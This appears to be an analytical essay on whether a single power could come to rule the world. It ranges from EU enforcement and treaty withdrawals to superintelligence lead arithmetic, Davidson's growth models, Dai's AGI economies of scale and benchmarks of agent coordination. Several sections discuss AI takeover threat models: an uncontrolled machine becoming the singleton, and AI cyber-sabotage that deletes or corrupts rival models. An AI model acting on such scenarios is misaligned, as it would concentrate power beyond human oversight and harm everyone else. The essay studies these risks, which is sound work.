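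Poland's dispute over its judges shows how the European Union enforces its law. In 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay one million euros a day until it suspended a disciplinary system for judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from funds it owed Poland, and Poland later changed part of the system. This method works best against countries that receive more from the common budget than they pay in, so it would put less pressure on Germany, the largest net contributor.

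Money doesn't always get governments to comply. In 2015 EU governments voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, overruling the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary took none. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that Hungary had broken EU law, but by then the scheme had expired.

Six European countries signed a treaty in 1952 for a European Defence Community with a common army, but the French parliament refused to ratify it in 1954. Defence decisions in the European Union still require unanimity, and Craig noted that the Union couldn't stop Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq. Even on economic matters, its power hasn't grown in every respect. Between 1952 and 1967, the independent High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Union, set its own budget and made the final decision on some policies.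 Hooghe and colleagues found only one other international secretariat that makes any final decisions. It belongs to the Commonwealth, and its power covers only members that fail to pay their dues.

### Leaving as a substitute for the veto

In 2003 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against American tariffs on steel. The European Union prepared to tax about two billion dollars' worth of American goods in response, and the United States withdrew the tariffs within weeks. The WTO helped make the world's strongest state obey a decision it opposed, although the threatened penalty came from another large economy. However, a member that can't block a decision may be able to disable the body that made it.

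The United States later refused to approve new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses at the first stage can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that can't be heard. Some members have agreed to use a substitute appeals process among themselves, but they can't force other countries to join.

Weaker states have done something similar. GIGA describes how the Southern African Development Community set up a tribunal modelled largely on the European Court of Justice. After the tribunal ruled against Zimbabwe in a human rights case, Robert Mugabe's government refused to comply and persuaded other members to sideline the tribunal and eventually abolish it. The tribunal's strong formal powers made it a target, and it had too little support to survive.

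States can also leave international bodies and treaties, or let treaties lapse. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 and that month also ordered its withdrawal from 66 international bodies and treaties, including the UN's framework convention on climate change. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

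*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, whose data end in 2014 and 2015, finds that organisations usually survive a member's withdrawal and that many leading regional powers return, often after reforms. The United States has left UNESCO twice, returned twice and is due to leave again in December 2026. But an organisation that survives by making itself acceptable to a departing member hasn't shown much authority over that member. UNESCO's abolition of the veto matters less if a member that dislikes its decisions can leave.

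States are still making new agreements. A treaty to protect marine life on the high seas took effect in January 2026. If consensus fails, three quarters of its members can create a protected area, but a member that objects within 120 days, on grounds the treaty allows, isn't bound by the decision. The treaty extends the reach of international agreements over the oceans but leaves each state largely free to refuse.

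### Is Bostrom's top rung cooperation or authority?

The record since 1920 suggests that the top level of Bostrom's progression mainly reflects growing cooperation. Authority has also grown, as the scores show, but mostly over technical subjects and weaker states. The Security Council, the strongest example of global authority, depends on the consent of the five states that a singleton would most need to control. Mearsheimer is therefore mostly right about security, but less right about trade, where the threat of retaliation has sometimes led even the United States to change its policy.

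Bostrom could reply that authority often grows out of cooperation. From 1781 the thirteen American states had a congress that couldn't tax them and couldn't change its founding rules unless every state agreed. By 1789 most of them had replaced it with a government that could tax, raise an army and enforce its laws. Rhode Island held out until 1790, when Congress was preparing to cut off its trade. So a weak union can become a state within a decade, even when one member objects.

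But the American states were used to a common ruler, had just fought a war together and still feared Britain and Spain. A world union would have no outside enemy, and its strongest members would start with nuclear weapons. The European Union still has no common army more than seventy years after the French vote of 1954, even though its members are much closer to one another than the world's great powers are.

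## Could the first builder of superintelligence become the world's government?

Great powers have refused to accept a common authority, but a power with a large enough technological lead would not need their agreement. The first builder of superintelligence could gain such a lead if its AI improved much faster than rivals could respond. Today's leading developers are only weeks or months apart, and at the recent pace of progress, a lead of a few months is not enough to dominate anyone. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether AI progress speeds up dramatically and on what other states do as it does.

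### From an AI project to a government

Forethought argues that whoever builds AGI has to decide what goals and rules it follows. If the builders know how to make it obey, the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say. The board would then control the AGI and any systems it designs.

An intelligence explosion then gives the project superintelligence and, with it, a decisive strategic advantage. The project might automate almost the whole economy, raise its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. At that point it would be the world's government in practice, though it could choose to give power back, for example by publishing its models. Forethought calls these possibilities speculative.

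If the builders could not control their system, any resulting singleton would be the machine rather than the builders. A project could also have a decisive advantage and decline to use it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that a human group might hold back because it was unsure of success or unwilling to make the sacrifices required, and that an AI might have fewer such inhibitions.

Whether the project gains a decisive advantage depends on the explosion's speed, scale and concentration. Speed is how fast capabilities grow, and scale is how far they grow before reaching a limit. A very fast explosion that stopped after one doubling would leave the leader with at most twice its rivals' capability. Concentration is how much of the work the project can do without outsiders. If every stage required new chips from Taiwan, Taiwan could stop the explosion by refusing to sell them.

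Bostrom expected the number of competing projects to depend on how quickly AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence. If the transition took days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second one started. If it took decades, several projects would probably be going through it at the same time. If it took months or a few years, he thought either outcome was possible.

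### What is a four-month lead worth?

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one *L* months behind the other, and capability doubles every *D* months. The leader's capability is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times its rival's.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lead |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| Month | 16 times |
| 2 weeks | About 400 times |

If two projects' capabilities both double every month, a four-month lead makes the leader 16 times as capable as its rival. Doubling the lead squares the advantage, so an eight-month lead makes it 256 times as capable. "Capability" is a loose term here, since a project with 16 times its rival's research output would not necessarily have 16 times the military power.

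The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), argued that a singleton is unlikely unless the doubling time is much shorter than the gap to the nearest competitor, and he doubted that it would be. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a four-month lead may amount to a single generation of models. Building more chips and power stations also takes months or years. However, an AI might progress faster by learning new skills without being retrained or by improving the software around it.

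The table assumes that the advantage stays constant, which is true only if capability grows by the same percentage each month. In a simple model, the rate of growth depends on the capability *C* already reached:

d*C*/d*t* = *C*^*p*

If *p* is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's stays constant. If *p* is 1/2, improvement gets progressively harder, and one solution is *C* = *t*²/4. A leader with a four-month head start is four times as capable as its rival eight months after starting, but only 1.23 times as capable after forty. If *p* is 2, each improvement speeds up the next so much that capability would become infinite at some date *T*. A leader with the same head start is 5 times as capable as its rival a month before *T* and about 18 times as capable a week before. Physical limits would stop real growth before *T*, but the leader might have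 won by then.

Millidge thought the evidence weakly favored diminishing returns, because AI developers have to keep multiplying their resources to get equal improvements. He cited Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the number of components on a chip, as a possible counterexample, since he did not think research spending had grown exponentially throughout. But chip companies greatly expanded their research over that period, which may weaken the example. None of this evidence comes from AI systems that do most of the research themselves, and no one can yet measure *p* for those systems.

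### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. That 49-month lead in the most powerful weapon yet made was far longer than any current lead in AI, but it did not produce a singleton.

One reason is that the Americans were slow to turn the lead into weapons. According to declassified US government figures, they had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. By the time they had a large arsenal, their monopoly was nearly over. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing in Europe.

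Even with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, the United States could not impose its will in a crisis. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off road and rail access to West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but the blockade lasted eleven months, while Western aircraft supplied the city.

The Americans also overestimated how much time they had. Weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. A leading AI project might also underestimate its rivals, or it might overestimate them and cut corners on safety.

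The American atomic monopoly is good evidence that a country can fail to exploit a long lead. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because atomic bombs could destroy cities but not govern them, and having a bomb did little to help its owner invent a better one. Superintelligence might be able to govern and to help design its successor, and a project can copy software far faster than a reactor can make plutonium. The first builder's lead might therefore keep growing, and the builder might be able to disarm an enemy without destroying it.

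### Companies, states and coalitions

Private companies are building the most advanced AI, but Forethought considers a company less likely than a state to end up ruling the world. The company's home government begins with far more physical force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the danger becomes obvious. But officials would have to notice in time and be willing to act. A very fast intelligence explosion inside a data centre might give them little warning, and they might already depend on the company's AI.

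Even without interference, a company would find it hard to acquire enough physical power. In an appendix to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson wrote that the company would first need to monopolize the best AI, perhaps by being first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Then, before anyone caught up, it would have to build more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world owns, which Davidson put at about $400 trillion.

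Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months. If its robots and factories doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion. But Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if the company first went through an explosion in software alone. He still thought a company could succeed only if its government did not intervene.

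A national project would have no stronger government above it, but other countries could put pressure on it. According to Forethought, they could threaten to go to war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless the leader shared its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop because it would have more military power and fewer outside rivals, and could include every country in the chip supply chain. But its members would have to stay united and agree on who controls the AI before it became too powerful for any of them to contest.

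### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also reach a dominant position without a sudden explosion or an attack, simply by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. Consider a country with 25 percent of world output, roughly the American share today. Its economy is a third the size of all the others combined. To reach 75 percent, it has to become three times their combined size, so it must grow ninefold relative to them. If it grows at 30 percent a year and the others at 3 percent, compounding continuously, the time required is:

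ln 9 / (0.30 − 0.03) = 8.1 years

The country would pass 50 percent after about four years and 99 percent after about 21. But the result depends heavily on how fast the others grow. If they copied enough of the new technology to grow at 20 percent a year, the country would need about 22 years to reach 75 percent.

Davidson examined a more extreme case, in which AI and robots act as extra workers, so more output pays for more labour and growth keeps accelerating. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much. In Davidson's equation, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a bigger economy pulls further ahead:

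*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the pace. If one economy starts with 60 percent of world output and the other with 40, the larger has 86 percent once its output has grown tenfold and 98 percent once it has grown a hundredfold.

If every country got the technology at once and those outside the United States traded freely with each other, they would form a bloc with 75 percent of world output and outgrow the United States. Davidson concluded that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He estimated that the United States would reach about 70 percent if its share rose as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution, when it grew about eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

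No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive at first. Davidson imagined every country's output falling by two thirds. A leader that started with more than half of world output would still be ahead. If output then doubled at least once a year, the leader would soon recover its losses. A credible threat to cut off trade might be enough to win the leader a very favourable deal.

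Davidson was least sure whether the leading country could stop others from copying its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell them advice. A German factory might build new robots to an American AI's instructions, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that made Americans richer. Davidson thought it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if a bloc of allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries and extended today's controls on chip exports. Secrets might also leak less once AI systems did the research, because no human employee would know them.

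A bloc also faces the risk that some of its members will later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal countries can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Countries that foresee this may refuse to join. A shared ideology might hold a bloc together. A single country faces less risk because its government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

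Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep a vast advantage even after others copied its technology. Forethought has suggested that SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity.

A very large share of world output would not make a country a singleton. Just after the Second World War, the United States made roughly half the world's manufactured goods but could not overrule the Soviet Union.

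### How could rivals stop the leader?

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle. Russia has roughly 1,700 long-range warheads ready for use, some on submarines. Even if the leader could destroy or intercept 99 percent of them, about 17 would get through. Superintelligence might help the leader find the submarines, build better missile defences or disable the systems that order a launch, but the leader would have to trust untested methods with millions of lives at stake.

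Deterrence works less well against a rival that is gaining power without attacking. A Russian threat to retaliate after an invasion is believable, but a threat to start a nuclear war over advances in American data centres is much less believable, since carrying it out would probably destroy Russia too. The leader in AI might therefore advance in small steps, none of them worth a war, until its rivals' weapons no longer worked.

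Rivals could also strike or sabotage the data centres, or steal the model. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at leading AI companies believe China has probably penetrated the companies already, and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it". Theft would immediately remove a lead in software but not a lead in hardware. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If each country used the same share of its computers, China could run only about a sixteenth as many copies of a stolen model as the United States.

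The leader could also sabotage its rivals. Millidge considered a cyberattack its fastest option, since an AI inside a rival's network could delete the competing models or quietly corrupt them. He thought defence usually had the advantage in computer security, but suspected a full superintelligence would be very good at attacking. Winning elections or buying up the market would probably take too long if the leader were only months ahead.

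The chip supply chain gives several smaller countries some influence. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of this chain. But the leader's existing chips would keep working if supplies were cut off. If better software on those chips were enough for an intelligence explosion, an embargo might come too late.

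Weaker powers could join forces, as they have against past conquerors, but that takes time. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were not all at war with Germany until 27 months after it invaded Poland. The LessWrong post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* uses "escape velocity" for the point at which an actor's power sustains itself before threatened rivals can recognise the danger, coordinate and respond. It argues that Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan did well while they moved fast and failed once they slowed down.

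Suppose the leader has 20 percent of the world's power and its rivals together have 80 percent. The leader's power must double twice relative to theirs to match it. If it doubles every year, the rivals have two years to organise, but if it doubles every month, they have only two months. Germany's enemies also had invasions to react to, while an AI leader might give its rivals no such signal. But the AI leader's rivals already know that such a lead is possible, and they may have advanced AI of their own to help them coordinate.

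Millidge compared competition among AI powers to strategy games in which a player who gets ahead grows faster and faster. Such a player rarely wins against human opponents, because the others see the danger and unite. He therefore expected several AI powers to balance one another, unless one improved extremely fast. He acknowledged that alliances form more easily in games than between states, because players can communicate instantly and care mostly about winning.

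The LessWrong post describes Meta's price war and some companies' support for openly released models as early signs of balancing against Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because companies cut prices and back rival products in ordinary markets too.

### How close is the race today?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 successive leaders through June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Some beat the previous leader by less than the margin of error, and a company could overtake its own model. Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the record has passed between companies since GPT-4.

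Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind either. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The true gap may be longer. Epoch AI also found that the highest score has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for the top open model, GLM-5.3, on computer security, the skill most useful for sabotage.

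The gap between countries is about as long. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the index since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Other recent comparisons differ on whether the gap is shrinking. In Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence reports that China's deficit on the LiveBench tests had fallen from 9 percent in May to 3 percent, with DeepSeek scoring 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the best Chinese model 47 points on another index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and forecasts that the gap will grow to as much as nine months. Test scores don't convert into months, so Epoch's estimate is more useful here.

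China has other strengths, such as generating about twice as much electricity as the United States. But Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's real constraint is advanced chips and memory, and that electricity can't make up for the shortage.

At the recent pace of progress, these gaps would not give anyone a decisive advantage. They might in an intelligence explosion, because the same number of months could bring far more progress. The gaps are also between released models, and a company may have a much stronger one that it has not released. Once AI systems do the research, the number of researchers a project has will depend on how many chips it can run them on, so a large advantage in computing power could matter more than it does now.

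Followers stay close partly because they learn from the leader's products. Chinese companies can train on the answers of American models and copy methods that American companies have already proven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from the United States in these ways. A leader in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have good reason to keep its best models to itself. If capability were doubling every month, a lead of 6.5 months would make the leader's AI about 90 times as capable as its rival's, and a lead of 13.5 months would make it more than 11,000 times as capable.

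## Would AI let a single organisation govern on a world scale?

A project that gained a decisive lead in AI would still have to run the world afterwards. Organisations become harder to run as they grow, and none has come close to running everything. According to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 percent. AI could remove much of the inefficiency caused by employees having their own aims. It would do less to reduce disagreement among the people an organisation governs, and it would make small organisations more capable too.

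### Why doesn't one firm do everything?

In 1933 the economist Frank Knight pointed out that the prospect of monopoly profits gives every firm a reason to keep expanding. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews the explanations economists have since offered for why firms stop. Ronald Coase gave one of the most influential in 1937. A firm can have its own employees do a job or pay an outside supplier. To use a supplier, it has to find one, agree on a price and check the work. Keeping the job inside avoids these costs but adds to the work of management, which gets harder as the firm grows. The firm stops growing when managing one more job itself would cost as much as paying a supplier to do it.

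Suppose a firm spends 100 on search and negotiation for each job it buys from outside, and *n* on managing the *n*th job it does itself. The firm then does 100 jobs itself and buys the rest. If AI cut management costs to a tenth, the firm would do 1,000 jobs itself. If AI cut buying costs to a tenth instead, the firm would do only 10. If both costs fell to a tenth, the firm would still do 100.

Management gets harder partly because of agency costs, the losses an organisation suffers when its staff pursue their own aims. A provincial official may take bribes or exaggerate the harvest. The ruler can send inspectors, but they may take bribes too.

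Information also gets lost on its way up a hierarchy. Suppose, as an invented example, that each manager supervises ten people and passes on 90 percent of what matters. With 10,000 people at the bottom, reports climb four levels and 66 percent of the information reaches the top. Eight billion people would need ten levels, and only 35 percent would arrive. If an AI manager could supervise 1,000 people and pass on the same share, the whole world would need only four levels, and 66 percent would reach the top.

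The economist Friedrich Hayek described a problem that even honest officials would face. In a 1945 essay against central planning, he argued that much economic knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which lorry is half empty today. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and people often can't put it into words. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions that depend on it.

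### Copies of one AI

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AGI would remove most agency costs. If every worker in a company were an AGI with the chief executive's goals, none would shirk or hide bad news, and the company would need few inspectors. Copies of one AGI could also rely on each other to share private information honestly, which people with different interests often can't do. A buyer, for instance, won't tell a seller the most they would pay.

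Some of the gains Dai had in mind would come from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company makes engines at a cost of 20 each and another turns them into boats at no further cost. Each is the only supplier, and the number of boats sold is 100 minus the price of a boat.

| | Price of engine | Price of boat | Boats sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 60 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 |
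| One merged company | 20 (internal) | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |

The merged company sells twice as many boats at a lower price and still earns more, because the engine division no longer adds its own markup. Two human companies could also merge, but the cost of managing a larger firm might cancel the gain. Dai thought AGI would nearly eliminate this cost. On efficiency alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. He thought some countries might foresee this, put all their productive resources under a single AGI and outcompete countries that refused.

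Dai also described a network effect that he called "coordination as an AGI service". A company that owned an AGI could rent it out to run other businesses, and any two customers could then deal with each other through copies of the AGI that trusted one another. Each new customer would make the service more useful to the rest, so customers would tend to choose the same supplier. That supplier could gain influence over a large part of the economy without owning it.

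All of this depends on the copies sharing the chief executive's aims. Hadfield and Koh warn that developers can't be sure what goals their systems pursue. Copying would make a mistake in those goals worse, because every copy would share it.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found Dai's argument compelling, assuming developers could align human-level AGI with a particular person. But he questioned whether differing aims were the main problem. In the large companies where he had worked, he had struggled because the company's plan was too big and complex to understand. Loyal copies would still have to tell each other what they knew, which would take time and computing power.

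Dai replied that a company of loyal workers could split into divisions that ran like separate firms, with the chief executive stepping in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah worried that each division might become the only supplier in its field, leaving the company unable to replace a bad one. By the end of the exchange, he was more convinced that differing aims cause most of the waste in large firms. Dai still had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

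They also disagreed about politics. Shah expected existing laws to stop companies from becoming so powerful, and worried more about a government its citizens could no longer control. Dai thought countries that limited concentration would fall behind. Shah asked what they would be competing for, since an inefficient country doesn't vanish as a bankrupt firm does. Dai answered that they would compete for military and diplomatic power, prestige and, eventually, a share of the resources in space. He recalled that many people in the West had favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, though he admitted this was also a warning against using theory to predict the future.

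Even if Dai is right about efficiency, his argument leads to one organisation per country. If the United States, China and India had equally good AGI, each could put its economy under a single system, and the world would have three such organisations. One would dominate only if it had much better AI or began with far more people, land and chips. Economies of scale therefore wouldn't give any of them a lead in capability, though they would make an existing lead more valuable.

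An AI organisation may also run into problems that human firms have never grown large enough to encounter. A single system might try fewer new ideas than thousands of rival firms, and it might make the same mistake everywhere at once. Hadfield and Koh cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes.

### Can the centre know enough?

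Loyal workers don't solve Hayek's problem, because the facts are still scattered among many people. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI may solve it by turning local knowledge into data. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Each of the three decides how much effort to invest, knowing that their later share of the profits will depend on what they could contribute to each possible partnership.

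A manager who owns her café can fall back on it if the partnership fails, so she has more reason to work hard. But headquarters can make her effort more valuable by directing both cafés together. Let λ be the multiple by which joint direction raises the value of her effort, and α the share of the value, without joint direction, that she could get on her own. In the formula for dividing profits, her partnership with headquarters has a weight of 1/6 and her position alone has a weight of 1/2. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when:

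λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

Joint direction would have to make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable if she could get half the value alone, or more than 1.3 times if she could get only a tenth. Central ownership can be better even below these thresholds, because headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés.

Now suppose a café is worthless without the manager's knowledge of her customers, and she can't pass that knowledge on. Headquarters gains nothing from owning a second café it can't run, and the manager loses her fallback. Local ownership is then better, as Hayek concluded. But if AI can extract her knowledge from sales records, the earlier condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, whose head office can now learn from sales data what only a local shopkeeper used to know. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries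 and less freedom for local managers.

Replying in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move outward from the centre. A chain's head office knows about marketing and supply, while much of the local work already follows a manual. If AI gave a café owner the skills of head office, she might not need the chain. This view has some support from research cited in *The Headless Firm* (2026), partly by Brynjolfsson himself, which found that earlier information technology led firms to decentralise. But Goldfarb's case depends on wide access to the best AI, which a project with a decisive lead would have strong reason to prevent.

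### Cheaper deals between strangers

AI also makes it cheaper to use outside suppliers. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe AI agents that can collect quotes from many suppliers at once, negotiate for months without tiring and check whether the other side keeps its promises. In Coase's account, firms exist largely because these tasks are expensive. If they became nearly free, a firm could buy much of what it now makes, and many small firms might do the work of one large one.

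Shahidi and colleagues expect significant changes in what firms make and what they buy, but they don't predict that small firms will win, and they leave superintelligence out of their analysis. They warn that if successful providers of agents have to build their own underlying models, the agent business will probably become as concentrated as the model business is now. Thousands of small, independent firms might then rely on the same few powerful AI suppliers.

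A similar trade-off applies to states. Alesina and Spolaore's formula for the efficient number of states, *N*\* = √(*ga*/4*k*), favours fewer states when people lose less by being distant from their government (a lower *ga*) and more states when government costs less (a lower *k*). AI could lower both *ga* and *k*, by fitting policy better to distant people and by doing the work of officials, but this is only an inference, since the model does not include AI.

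| Effect of AI | *ga* | *k* | Efficient number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Distance costs a quarter as much | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Government costs a quarter as much | 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Both cost a quarter as much | 4 | 0.25 | 2 |

AI might translate every law into every language and adapt schools or health services to each district, which would reduce the cost of distance for services that can vary from place to place. It would help much less with decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as whether to go to war. Some people also want their own government, however well a distant one serves them. The cost of government may therefore fall further than the cost of distance, in which case the model implies more states.

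### How well do AI agents work together?

Dai's argument assumes that copies with the same aims will coordinate well, but current systems often don't. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested teams of copies of one model in a simulated world where agents have to survive and make progress together. On the hard setting, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 17.5 percent for coordination, about the same as simpler agents trained on the task for a billion steps. Many models kept their agents alive for long periods, but the agents achieved little together. This supports Hanson's point that shared aims aren't enough for good coordination.

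Larger groups can also waste more effort. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents usually increased the number of tasks completed, but efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4 to 46.8 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. The agents struggled to answer requests and submit finished work in time. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents that could exchange messages for up to 100 rounds, and found that current models largely could not coordinate in teams of 50 or 100. It ran each set-up only once, so individual scores could partly reflect chance.

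*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared groups of people with groups of AI players in a simple guessing game. Each player picked a number without consulting the others, and the group tried to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. Human groups found the target faster when they learned how far off they were, but AI groups gained little from this information and did worse than people in most cases. The AI players kept changing their numbers when it would have been better for some of them to keep the same one. Training them to change their numbers less often reduced the gap.

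Copies do have the advantage that they may arrive at the same habits without discussion. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents could use a light to signal whether an animal was a cat or a dog. Most scored so poorly that they would have earned more by taking a safe reward. Gemini 3 Pro always used "light on" to mean "cat", so the signal worked between separate copies.

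A group's structure can matter more than its size. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and computing budget. The table shows how some of the teams performed relative to a single agent.

| Task | Structure of the team | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
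| Financial analysis | A central coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Agents talk directly to each other | +9.2% |
| Planning in a fixed order | Agents work independently | −70.0% |

Teams of agents did well when they could divide a task into separate parts. In planning, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central coordinator checked the work. Hierarchy can therefore be useful even when no worker has selfish aims.

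These experiments involved small groups and short tasks, and stronger models have since appeared, so they don't show the limits of what AGI could do. *AGIs as collectives* argues that copies of an AGI would need rules for working together, as people do, but could redesign those rules themselves. It also warns that members of such a group might have different goals, which would bring back some agency costs.

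### Governing people with other aims

Unlike a company, which can choose its workers, a world government would have to rule eight billion people who already disagree. The efficiency gains Dai describes come from giving the officials the same aims. AI could therefore make a government far more obedient to its leaders without making its citizens any more willing to obey. A taxpayer would still have a reason to hide income from an honest AI official, and two nations could still claim the same land.

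Automated government can also go wrong on a large scale. In the second half of the 2010s, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly pay by averaging their annual income. This gave wrong results for people with irregular work, and the government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people. The program used simple arithmetic, and a capable AI might have spotted the error. A caseworker who knew the recipients might have too, but the scheme had removed most human checking.

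AI could save a large state the most labour in surveillance. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and nearly twice as many informants for 16 million people, or roughly one watcher for every 60 people. At that rate, watching the whole world would take more than 130 million people, who would also need to be monitored. AI could read messages and recognise faces with a tiny fraction of that workforce. Hadshar warns that such tools could help small groups or authoritarian leaders entrench their rule.

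China provides some evidence that AI surveillance helps a government limit unrest. The economist Martin Beraja and his colleagues found, in *AI-tocracy* (2023), that local governments there bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But the Chinese state already had police and officials in every district who could act on what the cameras showed. A world authority would first have to install cameras and station enforcers, human or machine, in countries that might resist both.

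## Could rival powers use AI to bind themselves to a common authority?

Rival powers might create a common authority by agreement if they could trust one another to keep the agreement. They usually can't, because any of them may later grow strong enough to break its promises. An AI enforcer could help if the rivals built it jointly and none of them could corrupt or overpower it. The idea is sound in theory, but nobody yet knows how to confirm what such a system would do, and the rivals might have to finish building it while one of them was becoming more powerful than the others.

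### Why fight when a bargain is cheaper?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight at all. War is expensive, so two states that know how a war would probably end could avoid the expense by agreeing on a similar result in advance.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 in the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the two sides lose *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ in the fighting, the range runs from *p* − *c*ᴬ to *p* + *c*ᴮ, and it widens as those losses grow.

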